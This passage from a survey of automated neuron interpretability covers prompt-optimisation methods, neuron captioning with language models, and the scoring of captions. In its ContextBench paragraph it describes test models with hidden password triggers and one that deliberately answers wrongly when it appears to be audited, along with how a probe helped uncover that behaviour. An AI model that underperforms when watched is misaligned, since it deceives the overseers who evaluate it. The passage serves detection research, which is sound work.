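GCG usually produces gibberish, because nothing in its objective rewards readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added such a reward. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), scores a prompt t of n tokens by

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t), with C(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The prompt's cross-entropy, C(t), is low when the text is easy to predict. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, which is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely tokens at each step. Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as within the normal range. The weight λ sets how much activation the program gives up for fluency.

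Two prompts generated for a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, show the effect of λ. The prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" produces an activation of 7.34 and has a cross-entropy of 3.48, compared with 10.16 and 8.16 for "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,".

| Prompt | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 7.34 − 0.3 × 3.48 = 6.30 | 7.34 − 3.48 = 3.86 |
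| Garbled | 10.16 − 0.3 × 8.16 = 7.71 | 10.16 − 8.16 = 2.00 |

The garbled prompt wins at λ = 0.3 and the readable one at λ = 1. They tie at about λ = 0.6. The best value varies from neuron to neuron and nobody knows it in advance, so EPO searches with several values at once:

1. The program starts with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, it computes the gradient of the objective and lists the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
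3. It makes 32 copies of each prompt, replaces one token in each copy with a token from the lists, and runs the model on all 256 copies.
4. For each value of λ, it keeps the copy with the highest score. The same copy can win for several values.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, it picks a λ at random, keeps only the best prompt for that value and rebuilds the population from it. This helps the search escape from local maxima.

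The result is a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which none is both more fluent than another and activates the neuron more strongly. For one neuron in Pythia's second layer, the frontier includes a fairly fluent prompt with an activation of 2.59 and a cross-entropy of 4.4 and, at the other end, a string of fragments with an activation of 6.71 and a cross-entropy of 12. Researchers can decide afterwards how much fluency to give up for a higher activation.

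Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron from the worked example, which responds to phrases that introduce examples. It fires on "for example", "i.e." and "so if", on the Spanish "ejemplo", and on misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example, if" also activated it strongly, which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several cues. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting prompts, so a single failed run is weak evidence about a neuron.

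At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is normal for real text, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the 64 top-activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. EPO's advantage was less clear when the target was a random direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. EPO reached higher values there than a search through 100 million tokens when cross-entropy had no limit, but the search did slightly better when the limit was 6.

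Datasets are also faster for large surveys. One pass through a dataset can record the activations of thousands of neurons, whereas EPO needs a separate search for each. A run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so covering the 458,752 Llama neurons that Choi and colleagues captioned would take that processor nearly three years. EPO is more practical for a few neurons, or for a direction that no existing survey covers.

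### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to avoid the local maxima that trap GCG and EPO. They found that GCG reached higher activations when it started from a prompt written by the model than when it started from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Even when runs started from the same prompt, their final activations typically spanned a range equal to a fifth of the feature's highest activation on the dataset.

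ADAPT builds its starting prompts with a beam search. It begins with single tokens, extends each sequence with tokens that have high probability under the model, keeps the sequences with the highest activations, and repeats. It also inserts tokens in the middle of a sequence, because it measures the activation at the last token. If it could only add tokens at the end, then for a feature that fires only on "foo", it would keep adding "foo" and never improve the words before it.

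After the beam search, the program improves the prompts for 25 rounds. In each round, it either makes GCG's gradient-guided swap or replaces a token with one the model predicts at that position, with equal probability. The second method needs no gradient and can find useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low.

The prompts belong to three groups, each started from a separate beam search. Each group keeps its best prompts even if another group has better ones. The remaining places go to the prompts that improve most on their own group's previous best, up to a limit per group. Otherwise, minor variations of one early success could fill the whole population.

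ADAPT also penalizes text that is hard to predict, but mainly in later rounds. The penalty's weight in round t is

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s(t − t_mid)))

where t_mid is the round in which the weight rises fastest and s controls how suddenly it rises. Cardoso and colleagues set λ_max to 3. If t_mid were 15 and s were 0.5, the weight would be about 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The program can therefore find a strong pattern first and tidy the text later. An optional threshold exempts prompts that are already fluent enough.

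ADAPT was tested on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The features varied in how often they fire, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, a beam search that doesn't use gradients, on 84.0%. GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which helps explain why combining the two approaches worked.

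This comparison measured only activation, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because much of its search goes toward fluency. GCG also got six independent attempts per feature, and only the best one counted. The results are better evidence that ADAPT finds highly activating prompts than that EPO is bad at finding readable ones.

Three raters, one of them an author, scored the readability of prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. Adding a constant fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change its ratings, and larger penalties lowered its activations. GCG prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (r = 0.645). But the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its top-activating examples, which makes a pattern much easier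 to find in an odd prompt.

In a smaller experiment, Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that activate two features at once. For a feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, one prompt contained "Stark magnet" (Stark is the surname of a Marvel character). Some pairs were impossible to activate together, for instance because each feature fires only on its own narrow set of tokens.

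### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that write text to produce a chosen activation or behavior. It contains 205 SAE features from Gemma and Llama models, 500 short stories in which the method must rewrite a sentence to change the next word, and 10 models with hidden triggers. For the SAE features, only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count. Cross-entropy agreed closely with human judgements of fluency on a subset of texts, but the upper limit of 9 is generous compared with the 6 that Thompson and colleagues used for their 12-token prompts.

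Under these rules, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the features and the top dataset example on 95.1%. In Cardoso and colleagues' test, GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. The results are compatible because most of GCG's prompts fell outside ContextBench's fluency range. Which method is better depends on whether the text has to be readable.

Graham and colleagues proposed two improvements to EPO. EPO-Assist periodically gives GPT-4o the current prompts, and GPT-4o writes variations for the search to refine. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus some random ones, and has a second language model fill in the rest. Both can change several tokens at once instead of swapping one at a time. EPO-Assist beat standard EPO on 57% of the features and EPO-Inpainting on 60%, so the gains are modest.

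The stories show how a program can satisfy the objective without doing what the researchers intended. In a story about a healthcare plan, EPO had to make "rash" the likely description of the plan. It wrote a nonsensical sentence that mentioned shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely, but in its medical sense.

The models with hidden triggers were much harder. EPO found one-word passwords in about 5% of attempts and never found longer ones, because a single correct token brings no reward until the rest of the password is correct. One model answered questions wrongly when it appeared to be under audit, and EPO failed to find text that triggered this behavior. When Graham and colleagues trained a probe to detect the audit trigger and had EPO maximize the probe's direction inside the model, the prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. An internal target can therefore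 make the search far easier, but training this probe required examples of the trigger that the search was supposed to find.

### What odd prompts reveal about ordinary text

An odd prompt can reveal a response that also occurs in ordinary text but is rare in the dataset. "Exmaple" is a fairly common typing error, but a search might have to cover a lot of text to find it. Graham and colleagues describe an SAE feature whose dataset examples suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but EPO found higher activations with famous people from the past. Another feature had a misleading caption on Neuronpedia, a public website of captioned features. GPT-4o followed the caption and wrote texts that activated the feature only weakly. The EPO-based prompts reflected that the feature fires mostly on the number "1".

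These prompts are much weaker evidence of what a neuron usually does. Activations above 5 in Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron come mainly from example phrases, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. Even the strongest prompts for a neuron in Pythia's third layer had no clear theme, and included words like "modules", list numbers such as "1:" and the word "depending".

A high activation is also weak evidence that a neuron has a describable meaning. EPO can generate text that activates random directions in the residual stream far more strongly than random prompts do, and there is little reason to expect a random direction to correspond to one concept.

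Graham and colleagues favour fluent prompts because these are more likely to occur in real use, but Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency is necessary, since their strongest prompts were usually interpretable without it. Neither fluency nor strength shows which part of a prompt matters, so Thompson and colleagues replaced the tokens one position at a time and measured how far the activation fell. For one early-layer neuron, only tokens near the end mattered, while neurons in later layers also depended on earlier words.

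Researchers can then put the important tokens into ordinary sentences. If "exmaple" activates the neuron in a normal email as well as in a garbled prompt, the response is real, although it may account for only a small share of the neuron's activity. If the activation disappears, the original activation probably depended on a combination of tokens that the model would rarely encounter.

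## Turning activating inputs into a caption

A neuron's top-activating images or passages usually have several things in common. For example, fifteen photographs of sheep on a hillside all show sheep, grass, animals and daylight. Whoever writes the caption has to choose among these. Captioning methods differ mainly in how they make that choice and in what they show the explainer, the model that writes the caption.

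### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) presented MILAN, which captions neurons in image networks. MILAN collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most, called its exemplars, and marks the regions where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. For example, one neuron in a scene classifier activates on grass near animals but not on grass without animals.

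Existing collections of image captions mostly describe the whole scene in a single picture, so Hernandez and colleagues made their own. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, showed each neuron's exemplars to three crowdworkers, and asked what the marked regions had in common. They then trained two models on the resulting 60,000 captions. The first looks at the exemplars E and estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe them with the caption d. The second never sees an image, and estimates p(d), the probability that a person would give the caption d to any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the caption with the highest value of

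log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

The second term favours specific captions, because people rarely use them for other neurons. With invented probabilities for the grass neuron, and natural logarithms:

| Caption | p(d) given E | p(d) | Value at λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.012 | 0.01 | −4.42 | −3.50 | 0.18 |
| grass near animals | 0.006 | 0.00001 | −5.12 | −2.81 | 6.40 |
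| grass animals beside | 0.00002 | 0.000000001 | −10.82 | −6.68 | 9.90 |

Without the second term, "animals" scores highest. At λ = 0.2, the value that Hernandez and colleagues chose, "grass near animals" does. At λ = 1, the ungrammatical caption scores highest because almost nobody would write it about any neuron. MILAN also guards against this by comparing only 50 captions to which the first model assigns a high probability.

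"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" tests MILAN by leaving one network at a time out of the training data and comparing the captions for its neurons with human ones. The comparison uses BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. Across four networks, scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.34 without the second term, which penalizes generic captions, and from 0.31 to 0.38 with it. The gain was large on some networks but only 0.01 on one. Labels from Network Dissection, the fixed-list system, scored between 0.21 and 0.25.

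MILAN made some odd mistakes. It captioned a neuron for brass instruments as "noodle dishes", left cupcakes out of its caption for a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes, and sometimes described the surroundings of the marked regions. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) blame the small training set, which they say makes MILAN unreliable on neurons unlike those it learned from.

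### Captions from general-purpose models

Bai and colleagues' own method, Describe-and-Dissect, requires no training. It first crops the most activating images around the regions that activate the neuron and adds these crops to the dataset. BLIP, a general image-captioning model, then captions each top-activating image or crop. GPT-3.5 uses these captions to generate five descriptions of what most of them share. Finally, an image generator produces pictures from each description, and the method selects a description based largely on how strongly its pictures activate the neuron. In a crowdsourced study, people chose the method's descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the strongest competing method.

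The weak point is that GPT-3.5 receives only BLIP's sentences, so it can't recover anything they leave out. If a neuron detects stripes and BLIP writes "a zebra in a field", "a man in a tie" and "a road at night", GPT-3.5 is unlikely to identify the stripes. DEXTER's reports on classes have the same problem. Hernandez and colleagues had noticed that earlier work, which used a standard captioning model to describe clusters of images, similarly missed low-level similarities. Bai and colleagues make the opposite complaint about MILAN, that its captions are too confined to low-level properties. Both complaints may be right, because MILAN's captioning model learned from descriptions of small regions, while BLIP learned from descriptions of whole pictures.

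Neither method considers whether a neuron affects the network's decisions. Yamauchi and colleagues start from a decision instead. Their method, TEXTER, explains why a classifier assigned a particular photograph to a class:

1. It estimates how much each neuron contributed to the class score, using a technique called integrated gradients. The program raises the activations gradually from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient of the class score along the way, and multiplies the average by the neuron's activation. Suppose the score is the square of a single activation, which is 2. The gradient at the end is 4, which would suggest a contribution of 8, but the average gradient is 2, which gives the correct contribution of 4.
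2. It uses MACO to generate one image for the six neurons that contributed most.
3. It translates the classifier's features for this image into those of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space, with matching pairs close together.
4. It compares the result with 130 candidate phrases and returns the closest. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of these from the name of the predicted class, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 after looking at the photograph.

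For a photograph the classifier recognized as a cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots", while an earlier method that translated the features of the whole photograph returned "cushions".

"Whisker spots" is a more plausible reason, but most of the candidate phrases describe what a cat normally looks like. TEXTER could find that the classifier relied on a watermark, for example, only if one of the 30 phrases about the photograph mentioned the watermark. The explanation also covers six neurons at once, so it doesn't show what any one of them detects.

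### GPT-4 as explainer

A language model can read a neuron's top-activating passages directly, without a separate captioning model, as in OpenAI's 2023 procedure for GPT-2. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first steps of that procedure. OpenAI ran GPT-2 on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and kept the five in which the neuron had its highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 then received each excerpt as a list, with one token and its activation on each line, and wrote a short caption.

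The activations in this list are scaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The neuron's highest activation becomes 10, and negative activations become 0. In the invented passage "the agent learned a policy" from the first section, the activation of 0.1 on "the" becomes 0, the 2.0 on "learned" becomes 3, and the 6.3 on "policy", the neuron's maximum, becomes 10.

OpenAI's team noticed early on that the captions were often too broad. They asked GPT-4 to propose counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the caption. For instance, the caption "reinforcement learning" implies that the neuron should not activate on "insurance policy renewal". If the neuron does activate on "policy" there, GPT-4 can correct the caption. This raised the average score, although most captions still predicted activations poorly. The method also helps only if GPT-4 proposes a counterexample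 that reveals the error, such as the insurance phrase.

The format of the excerpts also matters. Writing the activation after every token makes a passage hard to follow, and Lee and colleagues found that it takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text. They tried showing the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations. Five of the authors rated captions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The new format raised the average rating from 3.49 to 4.31 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but only from 4.37 to 4.40 with GPT-4. Adding the exact activations to the simpler format made GPT-3.5's captions worse, so the weaker model seems to have struggled with the amount of detail.

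Later systems often mark the activating words in the text. In an example from the research group EleutherAI, brackets surround "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye", which makes it easy to see that the SAE feature or neuron responds to idioms. EleutherAI also tried asking the explainer to reason in steps before writing a caption. The explainer was asked to list some activating tokens, describe what the passages share, and then list the tokens that the neuron makes more likely to come next.

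### Transluce's trained explainer

Choi and colleagues, who work at the research organization Transluce, took advantage of the fact that the same explainer can write very different captions for one neuron. They proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 captions for each of 2,000 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each attempt used a different selection of 10 to 20 top-activating passages, and the worked example in the prompt also varied.
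2. A simulator scored the captions on passages that the explainer had not seen, and the program kept the best one.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these winning captions, so that it would write good ones more often.
4. The fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 captions for the positive activations of each of the model's 458,752 neurons and 25 for the negative ones. The simulator again picked the best.

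An explainer's attempts can include few good captions. For the Llama neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "stab", only one of five sampled captions was good. If each attempt has a one in five chance of being good, the chance of getting at least one good caption is 67% with five attempts and more than 99% with 25. But the benefit of extra attempts shrinks quickly. Choi and colleagues estimate that the original GPT-4o mini would need about 150 attempts to match 50 by the fine-tuned version.

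They also found the explainer did worse when its prompt contained more worked examples or it had to reason step by step. They suspect that both make the captions less varied, which leaves less variety to select from when the simulator scores them. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

Four people wrote captions for a few neurons, and the one with the highest scores, one of the authors, then captioned 100 random neurons. This person saw the same kind of passages as the explainer and could revise each caption after seeing the simulator's score. The automatic captions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human ones, and scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

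The comparison somewhat favored the explainer, which had 25 attempts per neuron while the person averaged about three. The simulator had also been trained on captions by a similar explainer, which may have suited it to that style. With a simulator that had no such training, the explainer averaged 0.38 and the person 0.34, a smaller but still statistically significant gap. The explainer seems to be about as good as a careful person at summarizing top-activating passages. Neither saw the rest of the neuron's activity, so this result doesn't show that either is good at describing the whole neuron.

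### Neurons that respond to images and text

Some models, such as LLaVA, process images and text together. LLaVA cuts an image into patches and converts them into image tokens, which it processes along with the text tokens. A single neuron can therefore respond to image tokens, text tokens or both. One LLaVA neuron activates strongly on the word "doughnuts" and on the parts of a photograph that show doughnuts. Another activates on words such as "walking" and "standing" and on image regions that show zebras walking or standing.

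Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, classified 352,256 of LLaVA's neurons by their 50 top-activating examples out of 23,000 images with descriptions. They scored each token's activation on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 10. They counted an example as visual if more than four image tokens exceeded 2, as textual if more than two text tokens exceeded 3, and as multimodal if it met both conditions. They assigned a neuron to a category if more than 80% of its examples belonged there. They found that 5.4% of neurons were visual, 14.2% were textual, 5.5% were multimodal, and 5.7% responded strongly to neither images nor text. The remaining neurons, more than two thirds of the total, had a mixture of examples. The visual and textual neurons were concentrated in the early and middle layers and the multimodal ones in later layers.

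GPT-4o wrote the captions. For text, it received tokens with their activations, as in OpenAI's procedure. For images, it received each picture with everything obscured except the patches with high activations. For one neuron whose top images all showed rooms, this masking changed GPT-4o's caption from "indoor settings or rooms" to "lamps".

### Weak and negative activations

Nearly all of these explainers see only the inputs that activate a neuron most. One practical reason is that OpenAI found its explainer did better with strongly activating excerpts than with random ones, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). Xu and colleagues found the same for LLaVA, where captions of textual neurons scored 0.240 when based on top examples and 0.149 when based on random ones. But they also took their scoring examples from each neuron's top 20, which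 favours captions of the strongest activations.

Most of a neuron's effect may be on inputs other than the ones that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a neuron most, the number that MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of the total change. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. The change was therefore eight or nine times as large on a top-15 photograph as on an average one, but 15 photographs are too few to account for much of the total. However, some of the remaining effect could be many tiny changes with no describable pattern, which a better caption would not capture.

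In some neurons, the weaker activations clearly have a pattern. One neuron in ResNet-50 activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dog-like animals. A caption based only on the images that activate it most would leave out the animals. Choi and colleagues report a similar problem in Llama, where neurons with captions about the Bible were active on passages unrelated to the Bible.

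Oikarinen and Weng solve this by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The description of the snow neuron begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image has a 90% probability of showing skis, 10% of showing a snowmobile and 0% of showing a sled, these terms give a predicted activation of about 2.6. The program fits the weights to images from the neuron's whole range of activations and uses at most ten concepts. The weighted sum covers far more of the neuron's behaviour than a caption of its top images, but the concepts must again come from a fixed list.

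OpenAI's scale turns negative activations into zeros. This does little harm in GPT-2, where a neuron's activation never falls far below zero. But Llama's neurons can have large negative activations, so the scale would hide half the behaviour of the neuron in the first section, which fires positively on the eastern Sierra and negatively on Puget Sound. Choi and colleagues largely fixed this by captioning positive and negative activations separately. However, each of these activations is the product of two numbers, so a positive activation can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones, and these two cases can have quite different functions. An explainer would need separate examples for all four combinations of signs to tell them apart.

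### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The top-activating examples also depend on the corpus, the collection of texts that researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer in several collections. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Those from a collection of novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used just one of these collections would have had a clear and confident but misleading caption.

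Bolukbasi and colleagues found similar behavior in 25 random neurons, using four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two annotators looked at each list of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. So the patterns were mostly real, but they didn't hold from one collection to another. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four. Patterns were about as common for random directions, appearing in 82% of lists.

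They suggest three causes. First, the collections differ so much that a simple classifier can usually tell from BERT's activations which one a sentence came from, so each collection covers only part of what the neuron might respond to. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations on all neurons. If a question about a song activates neuron 221 most, other questions about songs will probably rank high too, and the list will look like evidence for a song neuron even if the neuron doesn't track songs in general. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per list, while another found 0.56.

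Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection of text, this was true of 23 to 30% of the combinations of a word and a neuron. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9%, still far more than chance would produce. BERT's neurons therefore seem to carry some information that holds across collections, but a list of ten top sentences is a poor way to find it.

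The result may not apply equally to every kind of neuron. The neurons in this study are entries in BERT's output vector, whereas most captions for language models describe neurons inside a layer, just after an activation function. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word are less vulnerable to this problem, because their role should be the same in any context. It used the Pile, which combines many kinds of text, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two kinds. But it did not examine activations below the top range, so these neurons could do something else at lower activations.

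Tests of SASC give a direct estimate of how much the corpus matters. The system summarizes the short phrases that most activate a neuron or other component, and its developers tested it on artificial components whose correct descriptions they knew. According to Atkinson and Feucht, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions under normal conditions and about 67% with a restricted corpus. Even the restricted corpus came from the dataset that defined the components, which probably made the task easier than it would be for a real neuron.

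The simplest remedy is a more varied corpus. Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with a 10-billion-token sample of web pages because Llama was trained on both kinds of text. A more radical approach does not rely on top-activating examples. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses a short calibration text to approximate how some of GPT-2's early attention heads, which move information between tokens, summarize the surrounding text. The model's weights then show which first-layer neurons depend on that summary, including one that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. The method can find such a neuron even if the calibration text never activates it, but so far it applies only to this early part of a small model.

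### Familiar concepts

The caption also depends on the explainer, and explainers tend to describe neurons in terms of familiar topics. For example, the neuron from the first section tracked sums ending in 7 but got a caption about years and American presidents. OpenAI acknowledges that a neuron could represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for. An explainer that has learned to write like people is unlikely to describe such a concept well.

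The prompt can make a caption less accurate. Xu and colleagues, adapting OpenAI's prompt, told the explainer that each neuron "looks for some particular thing", asked for a single sentence, and discouraged lists of words. An explainer that follows these instructions will describe one topic even when the neuron responds to two, and may generalize when a list of words would be more accurate. The caption also depends on which model is the explainer. For one SAE feature in GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, the website of captioned features, GPT-3.5 wrote that it couldn't find a clear pattern. GPT-4o mini, given the same type of prompt, wrote "expressions of moral beliefs and spiritual concepts". The second caption sounds much more informative, but GPT-4o mini may have invented the pattern, since a stronger model can be better at both finding patterns and inventing them.

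Researchers have tried to correct this in several ways. Choi and colleagues sample many captions and select by score, so an unusual caption, such as a list of word fragments, can be chosen if the explainer writes it. Since May 2025, a version of OpenAI's prompt on Neuronpedia has also included the output tokens that a feature promotes most and an instruction to leave out stock phrases such as "phrases related to". The output tokens help because they indicate what the feature does as well as what triggers it.

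For neurons with several meanings, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several language-model agents to sort the activating texts into groups and caption each group, which works better than writing a single caption for all the texts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* offers guidelines for writing captions that remain valid over a wider range of activating contexts. In MAIA, a language model designs its own experiments on a neuron, so it can check its first guess before settling on it.

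A more drastic option is to give up ordinary language. Atkinson and Feucht point out that many high-scoring captions are extremely vague, and they quote a suggestion from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that explainers could write in a programming language instead. A line of code can state exactly that a sum ends in 7, but it would be much harder to write one for "moral beliefs and spiritual concepts".

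## Scoring captions by how well they predict activations

Someone who has read an accurate caption should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to new text. A caption's score on this test depends heavily on which texts researchers choose and how they combine correct and incorrect predictions into a single number.

### The simulation score

OpenAI's simulator, which sees the caption but not the true activations, predicts a value for every token on the explainer's scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted activations p:

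r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the test passages. For a test of only five tokens, the calculation could look like this:

| Token | a | p | a − ā | p − p̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −1.8 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −2.4 | −0.8 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 47.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −1.8 | 4.32 |
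| 5 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.8 | 0.72 |

The products add up to 58.4. The squared differences add up to 75.2 for the true activations and 48.8 for the predictions, so the score is 58.4/√(75.2 × 48.8), or about 0.96.

That is close to perfect, although the simulator predicted no activation on the fifth token, where the neuron fired. The third token accounts for 47.12 of the 58.4, so the score mostly reflects whether the simulator located the strongest activation. If the neuron fired on the fifth token because of a second meaning that the caption leaves out, the omission would hardly affect the score. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score either, so doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

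Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of test passages may contain hardly any activations to predict. A polysemantic neuron may also have no simple caption that fits all its activations, and OpenAI's team wanted to know how well their method would work if somebody solved that problem. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the team therefore also scored captions on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, which is called top-and-random sampling.

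### OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 XL

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to caption 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had captions that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team captioned larger models. People wrote better captions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored poorly.

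A low score can mean that the caption is bad, that the simulator is bad, or that the neuron has no short description. One of OpenAI's experiments helps distinguish these explanations. The team looked for directions, which are weighted mixtures of a layer's neurons, by repeatedly having GPT-4 caption the current direction and then having a program adjust the direction to raise its correlation with the simulator's predictions. In one layer, the directions they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The explainer and simulator were the same in both cases, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the neurons. However, the program directly optimized the score, so some of the increase may reflect quirks of the simulator.

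The 2023 figures are mainly of historical interest, because explainers and simulators have improved a great deal since then. Scores from different projects are also hard to compare, partly because they depend on the simulator. For example, Choi and colleagues' Llama captions scored much higher with a simulator they had trained for the task than with one without that training.

An average over neurons also gives each one the same weight, however much it contributes to the model's activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined these contributions in hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that supplied the most activation also tended to be harder to interpret. An average score can therefore overstate how much of a model's activity the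 captions cover.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. EleutherAI developed two tests for SAE features that take less compute and require only yes-or-no answers. Both tests also work for neurons.

In detection scoring, a language model reads the caption and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 passages that activated the feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that did not. The sample includes weak activations, which a test based on top-activating examples leaves out.

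In fuzzing, each passage contains marked tokens, and the scorer uses the caption to classify whether the right tokens are marked. If the caption is "idioms" and the passage is "he was over the moon to find", the scorer should accept marks around "over the moon" and reject marks around "to find". A scorer can do well at detection by recognizing the general subject of a passage, but fuzzing also requires it to identify the right words.

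Researchers often report the results as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive examples the scorer accepts with the share of negative examples it rejects. A scorer that answered yes to everything would correctly classify 50 of EleutherAI's 70 detection passages, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as for guessing.

EleutherAI estimated that, at July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $4,700 by simulation and $125 by detection or fuzzing. The average of a feature's detection and fuzzing scores correlated with its simulation score at 0.61, so the cheaper tests measure something similar but are not interchangeable with simulation. EleutherAI also found that its scorer was very bad at rejecting wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens and should have been easy to spot.

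### Rare neurons and false alarms

Suppose a scorer uses a caption to predict which passages activate a neuron. It catches 95% of the passages that do, and gives a false alarm on 5% of those that don't. Its balanced accuracy is 95%, which sounds excellent. But suppose the neuron fires on only one passage in 1,000. In 100,000 passages, the results would be:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
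|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer predicts firing | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Scorer predicts no firing | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 predicted firings, or about 2%, are real. With the same caption and scorer, 95% of the predicted firings would be real if half the test passages activated the neuron. The correlation between predictions and firings would be 0.90 on that balanced test but only 0.13 on ordinary text.

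The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for even half of the predicted firings to be real. Twenty non-activating passages are far too few to measure a rate that low. A caption with a false-alarm rate of 5% has a 36% chance of producing no false alarms on all twenty.

Testing on random text has the opposite problem. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on only about 0.01% of tokens, those that mention Socrates or Los Angeles. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so it usually can't show whether the caption is right about what activates the feature.

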